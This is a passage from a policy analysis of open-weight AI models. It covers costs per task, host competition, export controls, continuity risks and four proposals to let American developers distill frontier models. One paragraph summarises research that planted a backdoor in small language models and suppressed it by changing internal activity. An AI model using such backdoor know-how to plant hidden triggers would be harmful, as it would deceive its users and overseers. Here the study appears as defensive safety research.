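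Congress could remove the exemption, though courts might treat the publication of weights as protected speech. A federal appeals court took that view of computer source code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000. A new law would also have to stop publication in advance, since copies would reach foreign servers within hours. Chip controls can't remove a model from a rival's possession, but they would still restrict how many copies of a large model the rival could run and how quickly it could train student models.

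A funder that wants to exclude rivals must therefore do so through the license or the form of release.

| Form of release | Who could distill the model | Could export controls apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published under Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Generally not |
| Weights published under a license that excludes some countries | Anyone willing to ignore the license | Generally not |
| Weights supplied to vetted users under contract | Those users, and others if a copy leaks | Yes |
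| Permission to distill through a hosted service | Approved customers, and others who evade the checks | Yes for the weights, less clearly for the answers |

Excluding countries through a published model's license is the worst of these options. Meta did something similar when it withheld Llama 4 from companies based in the European Union, and law-abiding firms there had reason to comply. A Chinese developer accused of opening thousands of false accounts is unlikely to follow a license more carefully. The exclusion would also fail the Open Source Initiative's standard and leave universities with Chinese students or partners unsure what the license allows.

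Supplying the weights only to vetted users offers more protection but gives up much of what makes open weights useful. Independent evaluators would need permission, student models would have to stay private or carry restrictions, and a single leaked copy could undo the protection. Vetted access makes sense for a model with dangerous capabilities or a large lead over its rivals.

For most public models, the benefit to rivals depends on how far the model is ahead of what they already have. Olmo and Apertus give Chinese developers almost nothing, because the Chinese models are much stronger. If the best Chinese models are six months behind the closed frontier, a public model released a year behind it would help their developers little. One released on the same day as its closed equivalents would move rivals forward six months and undo much of what Anthropic's safeguards achieve. If the chip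 rule and the safeguards slow Chinese developers down, a public model a year behind the frontier would become more useful to them, so the funder should compare its model with the latest foreign ones shortly before each release.

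## Open weights and proprietary access compared on price, continuity and investment

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs as one benefit (Dille, 2026: *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Open weights remove the charge for the model but not the cost of running it, so a buyer who compares only advertised prices can misjudge the total cost. Cheap copies may keep a developer from recovering the cost of training, which is the main economic argument for proprietary access.

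### Price per token and price per task

In July 2026, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Input is the text a model reads, and output includes the reasoning it writes before answering. Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery warned that K3 reportedly used so many more tokens than Sol that its lower prices gave it no real advantage.

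Suppose Sol reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 to finish a task. At the July prices:

| Model and token use | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $0.50 | $0.60 | $1.10 |
| K3, same number of tokens | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| K3, twice as many of each | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.20 |

K3 is 45 percent cheaper if it uses the same number of tokens, but the saving disappears if it uses about 1.8 times as many. More output tokens often mean more input tokens, because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step.

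Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an average task on its benchmark index cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with Sol. K3 was only 10 percent cheaper to use, even though its output price was half of Sol's. The table adds other models from a second July comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026). The figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash, released at the end of the month, come from a chart that Willison described.

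| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 50 | about $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.04 |

Neither open weights nor proprietary access was reliably cheaper. GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level until Luna and another small closed model undercut it within about a week. DeepSeek then undercut them all.

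By September, K3 compared worse with Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* used a newer version of the index, on which K3 scored the same as Sol at its second-highest effort setting, but K3 cost $2.00 per task and Sol cost $1.18. K3 generated about 161 million tokens across the tests, compared with 51 million for Sol. OpenAI had cut Sol's price by then, but at the July price Sol would still have cost at most $1.77 per task, so the cut alone doesn't explain the difference.

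OpenAI made several such cuts. On July 30 it lowered Luna's price by about 80 percent, which would bring Luna's cost to roughly $0.04 per task if token use stayed the same. It left Sol's price unchanged that day but cut it in August to $4 and $20, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as promotional pricing. GPT-6 Sol followed in September at $2 and $10 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). That is a third less than Moonshot's list price for K3. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost $10 and $50 (OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra*).

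Open models may have helped cause these cuts, in which case they would also have saved money for people who never used an open model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that cheaper Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* linked the August cut to competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers. OpenAI credited the July cuts to more efficient systems, and the timing fits either explanation.

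### Competing hosts and running costs

If the license allows it, anyone with the weights and enough chips can sell access to an open model, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may sell it. Artificial Analysis listed 12 hosts for K3. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts that year, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23) and could partly reflect differences in model size.

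Competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of running the model, and that cost can be high. Morph, one of K3's hosts, charges $2.50 and $14, only a little less than Moonshot, even though it has no training costs to recover. K3's license may also discourage hosts from competing harder. According to Morph's summary, the license has a clause for companies with $20 million in revenue from selling model access. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (2026) jointly found that new licenses on Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Apache 2.0 would put no such limit on the hosts of a public model.

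K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Most take up half a byte, so the file is at least 1.4 terabytes. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, and without counting staff:

64 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.12 million a year.

At $0.94 per task, the same money would buy about 3,300 tasks a day from Moonshot. A hospital with fewer tasks would pay more to run K3 itself, but it might accept the extra cost to keep patient records on its own machines. The 32-billion-weight student model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 fits on a single chip, which costs about $17,500 a year. Permission to distill a large model may therefore save an organization that wants to keep its data in-house more than free weights alone would.

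Hosts can also differ in quality, so a buyer should test the host as well as the model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced an index that measures how much of an open model's accuracy each host preserves.

### Estimates of the savings from open models

Nagle and Yue estimated that companies could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers and handled about 1 percent of the market. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of its tokens and earned 96 percent of its revenue. In the summer, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models.

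For each closed model in each week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67 percent on GPQA, and an open Qwen model cost $0.18 and scored 75 percent. They then calculated the saving if all of the closed model's usage had moved to the open one. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among alternatives, and spending fell by between 57 and 80 percent. Applying the median saving to an outside estimate of the whole market gives

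70.6% × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion.

The calculation assumes that customers use the same number of tokens after switching, and the comparison of K3 with Sol shows how much that assumption can matter. At the average prices above, an open model saves 88 percent per token, but if it needs three times as many tokens, the saving falls to 63 percent. The estimate also leaves out the work of moving to a new model, which Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* would be costly in the short run. It doesn't allow for hosts raising their prices if most of the market suddenly wanted the same open models and there weren't enough chips to serve everyone. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, but he and Yue acknowledge that benchmarks and prices don't capture everything customers value.

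They also estimated that if open models hadn't existed, their users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more for the cheapest adequate closed models. This is closer to what open models actually saved people in 2025, though it excludes any effect on closed models' prices.

*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that open models generated 69.1 percent of tokens in a mid-2026 snapshot from OpenRouter. The low share in 2025 may therefore have partly reflected delayed adoption. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, however, 69 percent of the tokens would bring in only about 22 percent of the revenue.

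### Downloads and derived models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, measured the adoption of about 1,500 open language models, mainly by downloads from Hugging Face. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the leading developers covering November 2023 to July 2025, and they then collected daily totals themselves. They assigned each model to a region by its developer's headquarters.

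| Region | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama. Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are mostly fine-tuned versions that name the original model in a tag on Hugging Face. In February 2026, Qwen was the base for 69 percent of new derivatives and Llama for 11 percent.

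These figures are better evidence of what developers experiment with than of what businesses depend on. A download is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night counts many times, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers counts once. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of all downloads. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of similar size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell below its benchmark.

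A funder can also learn very little about distillation from the derivative count. The student models DeepSeek distilled from R1 would count as derivatives of Qwen and Llama, not of R1. A student trained from scratch on another model's answers wouldn't be counted at all. A public program that wanted credit for models distilled from its own would need to ask their developers to name the teacher model.

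The House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. They still found much of that use hard to track, because a company can rename a model, adapt it and build it into a product it sells to others.

Open models may be widely adopted without their developers making most of the money. In Interconnects, Lambert predicts that the frontier companies will form an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing. He expects open models to create more value in total, but he expects that value to be spread across many companies with smaller margins. On that view, free weights increase competition among hosts and application developers more than among the few companies that can afford to train at the frontier.

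### When access can be withdrawn

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign employees of American companies and foreign organizations defending against cyberattacks. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. On June 26, Anthropic said the government would let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. Fable returned to the public on July 1, 18 days after the suspension, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

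A company that already had an open model on its own machines could have kept working through such an order. Renting 64 chips for 18 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $55,000, which is cheap compared with closing a customer service department. But the company would need to have tested the replacement model beforehand, and the chips might be hard to find if thousands of other companies needed them that week. Hosted open models have capacity limits too. Days after K3's launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because of overwhelming demand.

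Having a copy of a model also doesn't guarantee permission to use it. Section 1651 and the China FIREWALL Act could require American agencies to stop using a Chinese model even if it still worked on their own servers.

Users of open models face a different risk to continuity, because the developer may never release the next version's weights. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its leading models earlier in 2026, then promised in July to publish Qwen3.8 Max. Thompson suspects that a speech by Xi Jinping in favor of openness prompted the change. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April without weights and did not release a version with weights until October. Beijing's reported talks about curbing foreign access are another warning sign.

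Economic incentives could make this happen again. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate how developers decide how open to be. They found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must have longer-term reasons for releasing models, and those reasons can change. A public funder can reduce this risk by committing money to several generations of a model and requiring each developer to release every generation openly.

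### How a full-openness mandate can backfire

A government could also require openness from private developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could leave customers worse off. Its theory has two periods. In the first, a single developer supplies a model to a company that adapts it for an app. In the second, a rival developer arrives and the app company can switch.

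The developer first chooses a high or low fee, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness here means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, tools and documentation. The app company then chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adaptation. In the theory, Q also equals the amount that people use the app. If each unit of use brings in θ and c sets the cost of adaptation, the app company's profit is

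(θ − w)Q − cQ² / (1 + η),

which is highest when

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.

A lower fee or greater openness therefore leads to more adaptation and more use.

In the second period, the app company can build on one of two kinds of knowledge. If it stays, its experience with the first model divides its adaptation costs by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is first-period use and k measures how much the company learns from it. If it switches, it can reuse what the first developer published, which divides its costs by 1 + η₁. Both developers offer the same low fee and full openness in this last period, so the app company stays if

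kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

When k is small, keeping the app company as a customer isn't worth it, so the developer charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the company leave. When k is larger, the developer keeps the high fee but limits openness to make leaving less attractive. When k is larger still, the developer charges the low fee so that the app company uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay.

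A full-openness mandate removes the reason for that low fee, because the customer will leave anyway. The developer therefore charges as much as it can while it has no rival. The table shows the effect for k = 0.26, using settings from one of Xu and colleagues' examples (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 0.5 or 2.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5). Welfare is the combined gain to both developers, the app company and its users.

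| | Developer chooses | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First-period use | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Second-period use | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| First-period welfare | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Second-period welfare | 129.1 | 137.5 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The mandate makes the rival's model easier to adopt later, but the harm from the higher fee in the meantime outweighs that benefit. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

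The trap is narrow in this example. The mandate lowers welfare only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the theory allows at these settings. It raises welfare if k is between 0.192 and 0.257, and changes nothing if k is lower, because the developer would have opened the model fully anyway. The trap can also disappear if experience with one model helps a company adapt another, as it often does in practice.

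The theory assumes that the developer controls the price of access. This assumption matters even more for downloadable models, because a developer that published its weights under Apache 2.0 would face competing hosts and might be unable to charge the high fee. The theory also takes model quality as given, so although it is a warning about how developers may change their prices, it can't show whether a mandate would stop them from training new models.

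Subsidies for using a model can go wrong in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5, and the government pays 0.5 per unit of use. For some values of k, the subsidy prompts the developer to switch from the low fee to the high one, so the app company pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8. At other values, everyone in the market gains, not counting the cost to taxpayers. A government that subsidizes access should therefore agree on the fee first.

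### Recovering the cost of a training run

The effect on investment is easier to see with round numbers. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and earns $100 million a month above running costs. Then open copies of similar quality arrive and competition removes the whole margin. Ignoring interest, the company's profit after d months without copies is, in millions of dollars,

100d − 1,000.

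It needs ten months to break even.

| Months before copies arrive | Profit or loss | Monthly margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$700 million | $333 million |
| 6 | −$400 million | $167 million |
| 10 | $0 | $100 million |
| 12 | +$200 million | $83 million |
| 18 | +$800 million | $56 million |

Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA in the first half of 2025, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. CAISI's estimates, which cover more kinds of ability, put the delay at six to eight months in 2026. Either delay would leave this hypothetical company with a loss. A general right to distill closed models would probably shorten the delay, since rivals could train openly on a new model's answers from the day it went on sale. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if Chinese developers have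 distilled closed models, as they are accused of doing, open models are already "largely hitchhiking" on closed developers' spending.

Thompson thinks the frontier companies would still profit. He compares AI to a commodity such as oil, where everyone sells at the same price and the producers with the lowest costs make the money. In his example, three suppliers can each produce ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers want 25 units at $20. The first supplier earns $100, the second $50 and the third nothing. The third goes bankrupt if it has debts or research costs to pay.

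He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic probably resemble the first supplier. They serve each level of capability for months before others reach it, they use their best models to cut their own running costs, and their models need fewer tokens per answer. He also expects demand for answers to grow faster than the cost of training, which would let companies earn less on each answer and still pay for the next model. For now, he says, a shortage of chips keeps prices well above costs.

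If the imaginary company kept $40 million a month after copies arrived in month 6, it would recover the remaining $400 million by month 16. Customers may not still want the model by then, because newer models can replace it quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 in September. But some of what a company spends on one model also helps it build the next, so the company doesn't have to recover all of that spending from a single model.

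Thompson's argument is plausible for the largest companies. K3's heavy token use supports it, but DeepSeek's very low prices don't, unless DeepSeek is selling below cost. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support. The argument is less reassuring for a smaller developer that, like the third supplier, trains an expensive model but lacks the scale to run it cheaply. Open copies could push such companies out and leave fewer developers at the frontier.

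### When the public pays for training

Public money shortens the time a developer needs without competition to recover its costs. If the government pays half of the $1 billion, five months are enough. If it pays the full amount, the developer can publish the weights on launch day without a loss, and hosts can immediately compete on price.

Much of what users then save is a transfer from taxpayers, who cover the $1 billion that customers would otherwise have paid. The gain to society comes from additional use. If the only users were banks that would have bought access anyway, the program would mostly subsidize them.

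A public model can also reduce the return on private ones. Suppose another company trains a similar model at its own expense and expects a $200 million profit from the 12 months before copies arrive. If the government publishes an equally good model after six months, the company loses $400 million instead. If it had known this would happen, it might not have trained the model. The government could avoid most of this effect by releasing its model at least ten months after the private one, or by funding something companies don't sell, such as a fully open model for research. A model as far behind the frontier as Olmo or Apertus would have little effect on companies' profit margins.

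Buying an existing model could be cheaper than training another. If the company has had its model on sale for six months and expects six more before copies arrive, it would lose about $600 million in earnings by releasing the weights now. By month nine, that loss would fall to $300 million. A government could offer slightly more than the company would lose and get a finished, tested model for less than the $1 billion cost of a new one. However, only the company knows its real margin, and it has an incentive to overstate both that margin and the time left before copies arrive.

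## Proposals to give American developers a right to distill

A government could change the rules for models that private companies have already trained, instead of paying for a model itself. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would do this, three of them designed for the United States.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to build competing models by training them on their models' answers, though many startups could afford to do so. A startup might want to build a coding model this way with 32 billion weights, small enough for a bank to run on its own machines. If it needed as much text as DeepSeek used for the smaller models it distilled from R1, it would have to buy about 800,000 answers of 5,355 tokens each. At the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra, the answers would cost about $214,000. Fine-tuning would add a few thousand dollars.

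### Who would get access, and to what

In July 2026, Ben Thompson of Stratechery proposed a law with two parts. The first would declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The second would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson intends this as an exchange in which the labs get protection from copyright claims and everyone else may build on what the labs learned from other people's work. Under the law, a startup could begin distilling a new model the day it went on sale and would pay the ordinary price.

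Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, called for something similar in September. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes him: "there should be an American distillation regime". Tan doesn't defend the use of stolen credentials. He thinks labs overreach when they dictate what paying customers may do with a model's answers, especially since the labs trained on other people's work without asking. He wants regulators to seek a balance where open models give people access while frontier models keep a price premium, and he admits that this is "a tightrope". Y Combinator's startups would be among those that benefit most.

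Sequoia Capital's Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler prefer a market in which labs sell distillation rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. Buyers could publish the models they train or keep them private. Access could lag behind the most advanced models and cover only certain capabilities, and the labs could meter and audit it. If labs didn't offer these rights voluntarily, the government could require them in major AI contracts. Sequoia invests in AI companies, some of which might want to buy these rights.

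In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a condition on the antitrust safe harbor that the leading labs are seeking from Congress. The safe harbor would protect labs from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security threats. In return, labs that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. American releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them. A startup that wanted to distill a model would have to wait for its release, but could then train on the model's full token probabilities.

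The oldest of the four proposals is mainly meant to help safety researchers. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it. The lab would train the analog on the same data and then distill the large model into it. The startup could then fine-tune the analog on code instead of distilling a model itself.

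| Proposal | Who gains | What they can use | Delay | Who pays | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | American companies, at least | Answers from models on sale | None | The distiller, at ordinary prices | No new tests |
| Sequoia | Verified companies in the US and allied countries | Selected capabilities | Negotiable | The distiller, through a fee | Audits of use |
| Manhattan Institute | Anyone who downloads the weights | Capable open-weight versions | A predictable schedule | The lab, in return for antitrust protection | Independent evaluators |
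| Upadhyay and colleagues | Anyone who downloads the weights | A model 0.5 to 5 percent as large | 1 to 3 months | The lab | The lab, with outside audits of compliance |

The license would matter to the startup as much as the release date. Upadhyay and colleagues specify a permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or the MIT License. If the model were released on schedule but under terms like Muse Spark Open's, the startup would not know whether it could train on the model's answers.

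### How useful a small research model would be

The size limit on analogs is meant to keep them from replacing the models that labs sell, but analogs within the limit could differ widely in ability. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student has 4.8 percent as many weights as R1, so it would just fit under the limit, and it reached 87 percent of R1's score on LiveCodeBench. An analog that good might give the startup nearly everything it wanted, and the lab could lose significant sales. An analog of R1 at the bottom of the allowed range would have about 3.4 billion weights. The DeepSeek students closest to that size reached only 26 percent of R1's score (the smaller one) and 57 percent (the larger one). A lab that wanted to protect its business would choose the bottom of the range.

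Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an 8-billion-weight analog at $92,759, including three years of hosting. They allow 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training, which seems far too little if the analog must train on the same data as the large model. With the 15 trillion tokens used for the first Apertus, the calculation is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

That would take about 500,000 chip-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, or $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. The real cost could therefore be ten times the estimate, but still only about 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

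The research case depends on whether safety methods developed on an analog also work on the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion weights and found a change to its internal activity that suppressed the backdoor. They transferred the change to models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, where the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to below 5 percent. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the method would work on a frontier model 20 to 200 times the size of its analog, because the largest model in the experiment was only six times the size of the smallest. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behavior may appear only in frontier models.

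### The reward for training

Thompson expects the labs to prosper under his law, partly because of their lower running costs. He also says that a company running a model collects data it can use to improve the next one, and that customers tend to stay with the coding tool they start with, such as Claude Code or Codex. A startup that buys 800,000 answers gets neither that data nor those customers.

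Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes the related argument that one critic of open weights can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open models will end investment in reaching it. If customers switch to open models, they have decided that the better model isn't worth its price. This is a good answer to complaints about rivals who build their own models, but it is less convincing when a law requires a lab to let competitors train on its models' outputs.

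The startup's purchase shows why labs would resist. If half of the $214,000 covers running costs, the lab keeps $107,000. But if one bank that had been paying the lab $1 million a year at the same margin switches to the startup's model, the lab loses $500,000 a year. Under Thompson's law, the lab would have good reason to raise its bulk prices, which other heavy users might also have to pay.

Sequoia's plan handles this better because the lab can set a fee to cover its expected losses. For a private model built for one bank, the fee might be $500,000 for each year of lost business. But if the startup planned to publish the model, any of the lab's customers could switch to it, and the lab would want more than any startup could pay. A voluntary market would therefore probably produce specialized private models and few open ones, although Meyer and Buhler's main concern is America's weakness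 in open models. Competition might lower the fee, since a lab gains little by refusing to sell if its rivals are selling.

A delay also preserves much of the reward, because it gives the lab time to recover its costs (ten months in the earlier illustration). Under the Manhattan Institute's trade, a lab would lose very little if each release came after foreign open models had caught up, but by then the startup could already distill those models.

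Upadhyay and colleagues cite Llama as an analog, writing that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its commercial API. This is weak evidence because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising. A company like Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models, has much more to lose.

### Foreign rivals

Thompson's law could be limited to American companies, but the model answers they bought would be easy to pass on. A startup might publish its training data, or a foreign developer might set up an American company to buy answers on its behalf. Labs would need to keep the right to forbid resale.

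The law could also make covert distillation harder to detect. A customer that sends hundreds of thousands of varied coding problems now looks suspicious. If many American startups did so lawfully, a reseller's traffic would blend in with theirs. Labs could ask distillers to register, which would bring Thompson's plan closer to Sequoia's plan of verified buyers and audits.

Sequoia's checks would protect the teacher's answers but not a student that the startup later published. Anyone, including Moonshot, could download that student. It would help foreign developers less than direct access to the teacher would, especially if the teacher was a year old when the startup bought the rights.

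The Manhattan Institute's plan and the analog mandate would both make weights available to everyone. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Limits on chips would do little about an analog that fits on one chip. An analog would also appear one to three months after the frontier model, well before Chinese developers usually catch up, so a good one could be useful to them as a teacher model.

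Supporters of American releases think that withholding models also does harm. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute notes that developers who want a model they can modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. The argument for release is strongest for models that Chinese developers have already matched.

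### Holding back dangerous capabilities

Thompson's law would only stop a lab from forbidding customers to train on its models' answers. The lab would keep its weights and could still refuse dangerous requests. Thompson does want fewer refusals in cybersecurity, arguing that the government should loosen the restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol so that defenders can use the best American models.

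Meyer and Buhler would let labs withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. The biological restriction would not hurt the startup, because a coding model doesn't need data about viruses. The cyber restriction is harder to apply. A lab could refuse to sell examples of working attacks, but the startup would still be buying thousands of examples of how to read, test and repair programs, and much of hacking uses the same skills.

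The Manhattan Institute's independent tests offer the best protection of the four, provided that evaluators also test copies with the safeguards removed. Tech Policy Press argues that government review should cover open models even though users can remove their safety controls. The rules would also have to cover models that fail the tests. If a lab could keep its antitrust protection without publishing anything, it would have a reason to want its model to fail. A better rule would require the lab to fix the model or publish an older one that passed.

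A more basic problem with the analog mandate is that it requires the small model to train on the same data as the large one, so a lab couldn't filter hazardous biology out of the analog without also removing it from its main product. That rules out one of the more promising safeguards for published weights. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that regulators could issue guidance on output filters, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a filter. Their plan also has the lab do its own security evaluation. The mandate would be safer if it allowed different data where safety required it, though the analog would then be a less faithful copy.

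In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned recent research by the company and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

### Legal objections

The contract objection to Thompson's law is fairly weak. Congress has banned particular contract terms before. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, for example, voids standard terms that stop customers from publishing honest reviews. Since 1991, European law has voided terms that stop a program's lawful users from observing and studying how it works. The US Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies to the states, not to Congress.

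The first half of his law would be harder to defend. Authors and publishers would lose claims that may be worth a great deal, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement suggests, and some would probably argue that Congress had taken their property without paying for it. If the law made all collecting of training data fair use, rather than only training on lawfully acquired copies, it might also excuse a company that downloaded pirated books.

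Labs have a stronger property objection to a duty to publish weights. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a lab's secret weights could well count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company's trade secrets were property. But it rejected the company's claim over data submitted after the law had made clear that the government might use or disclose them, because the company had chosen to submit the data in return for permission to sell its products. The Court limited that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that the government couldn't treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit and demand part of the crop in exchange.

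An antitrust safe harbor looks more like a special benefit, because companies have no general right to an exemption from competition law. Labs could also decline it. Both points make the Manhattan Institute's trade easier to defend than the analog mandate, which would apply to every lab that released a frontier model. The mandate's defenders could reply that releasing a small model is a modest disclosure, which Upadhyay and colleagues compare to what drug companies must reveal before generic versions can be sold. But generic drug makers normally have to wait for patents to expire, while the analog would appear within three months.

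Free speech is the least settled issue. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections in case they are. If courts treated weights as speech, a lab could challenge an order to publish them as compelled speech, and a developer could challenge a rule requiring government approval before publication. The Manhattan Institute's plan largely avoids both problems because labs would choose to take part, though courts sometimes strike down conditions that require people to give up a constitutional right for an unrelated benefit. Sequoia's voluntary sales would raise no such issue.

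### Antitrust protection as a bargaining chip

The Manhattan Institute's trade works only if labs want antitrust protection enough to publish weights for it. There is some evidence that they do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working with competitors could attract regulators, and notes that Anthropic has asked for official guidance on what safety coordination is allowed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation, but only on models already public. Lawfare suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulatory scrutiny. Agreements to pause development would be even riskier, because competitors who jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel.

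Others think the labs need much less antitrust relief. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes give labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". If Miller is right, the safe harbor is worth little to a lab, and few would publish a valuable model to get it.

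The government could also give away antitrust protection instead of trading it for a release schedule. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. If Congress granted broad protection without requiring anything in return, or if regulators issued reassuring guidance, labs would have no further reason to accept a release schedule. A legislator who favors the trade should therefore put the protection and the release schedule in the same bill.

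The safe harbor could even hurt the startup. Labs want to cooperate on stopping distillation, among other things, and if they share a list of suspected distillers, every provider might ban the startup at once. The protection should cover sharing evidence of fraud and stolen accounts, but not agreements about which customers to refuse or what terms to offer them.

Enforcement is simpler here than under a mandate, since a lab that missed a release would lose its protection. But by then the lab might already have benefited from two years of cooperation. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting each year's cooperation only if the lab made that year's release. Congress would also need a way to measure whether a model is "capable", or labs could meet the schedule with weak models. It could, for example, require a minimum score on private tests, set relative to the lab's best model from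 a year earlier.

### Federal contracts

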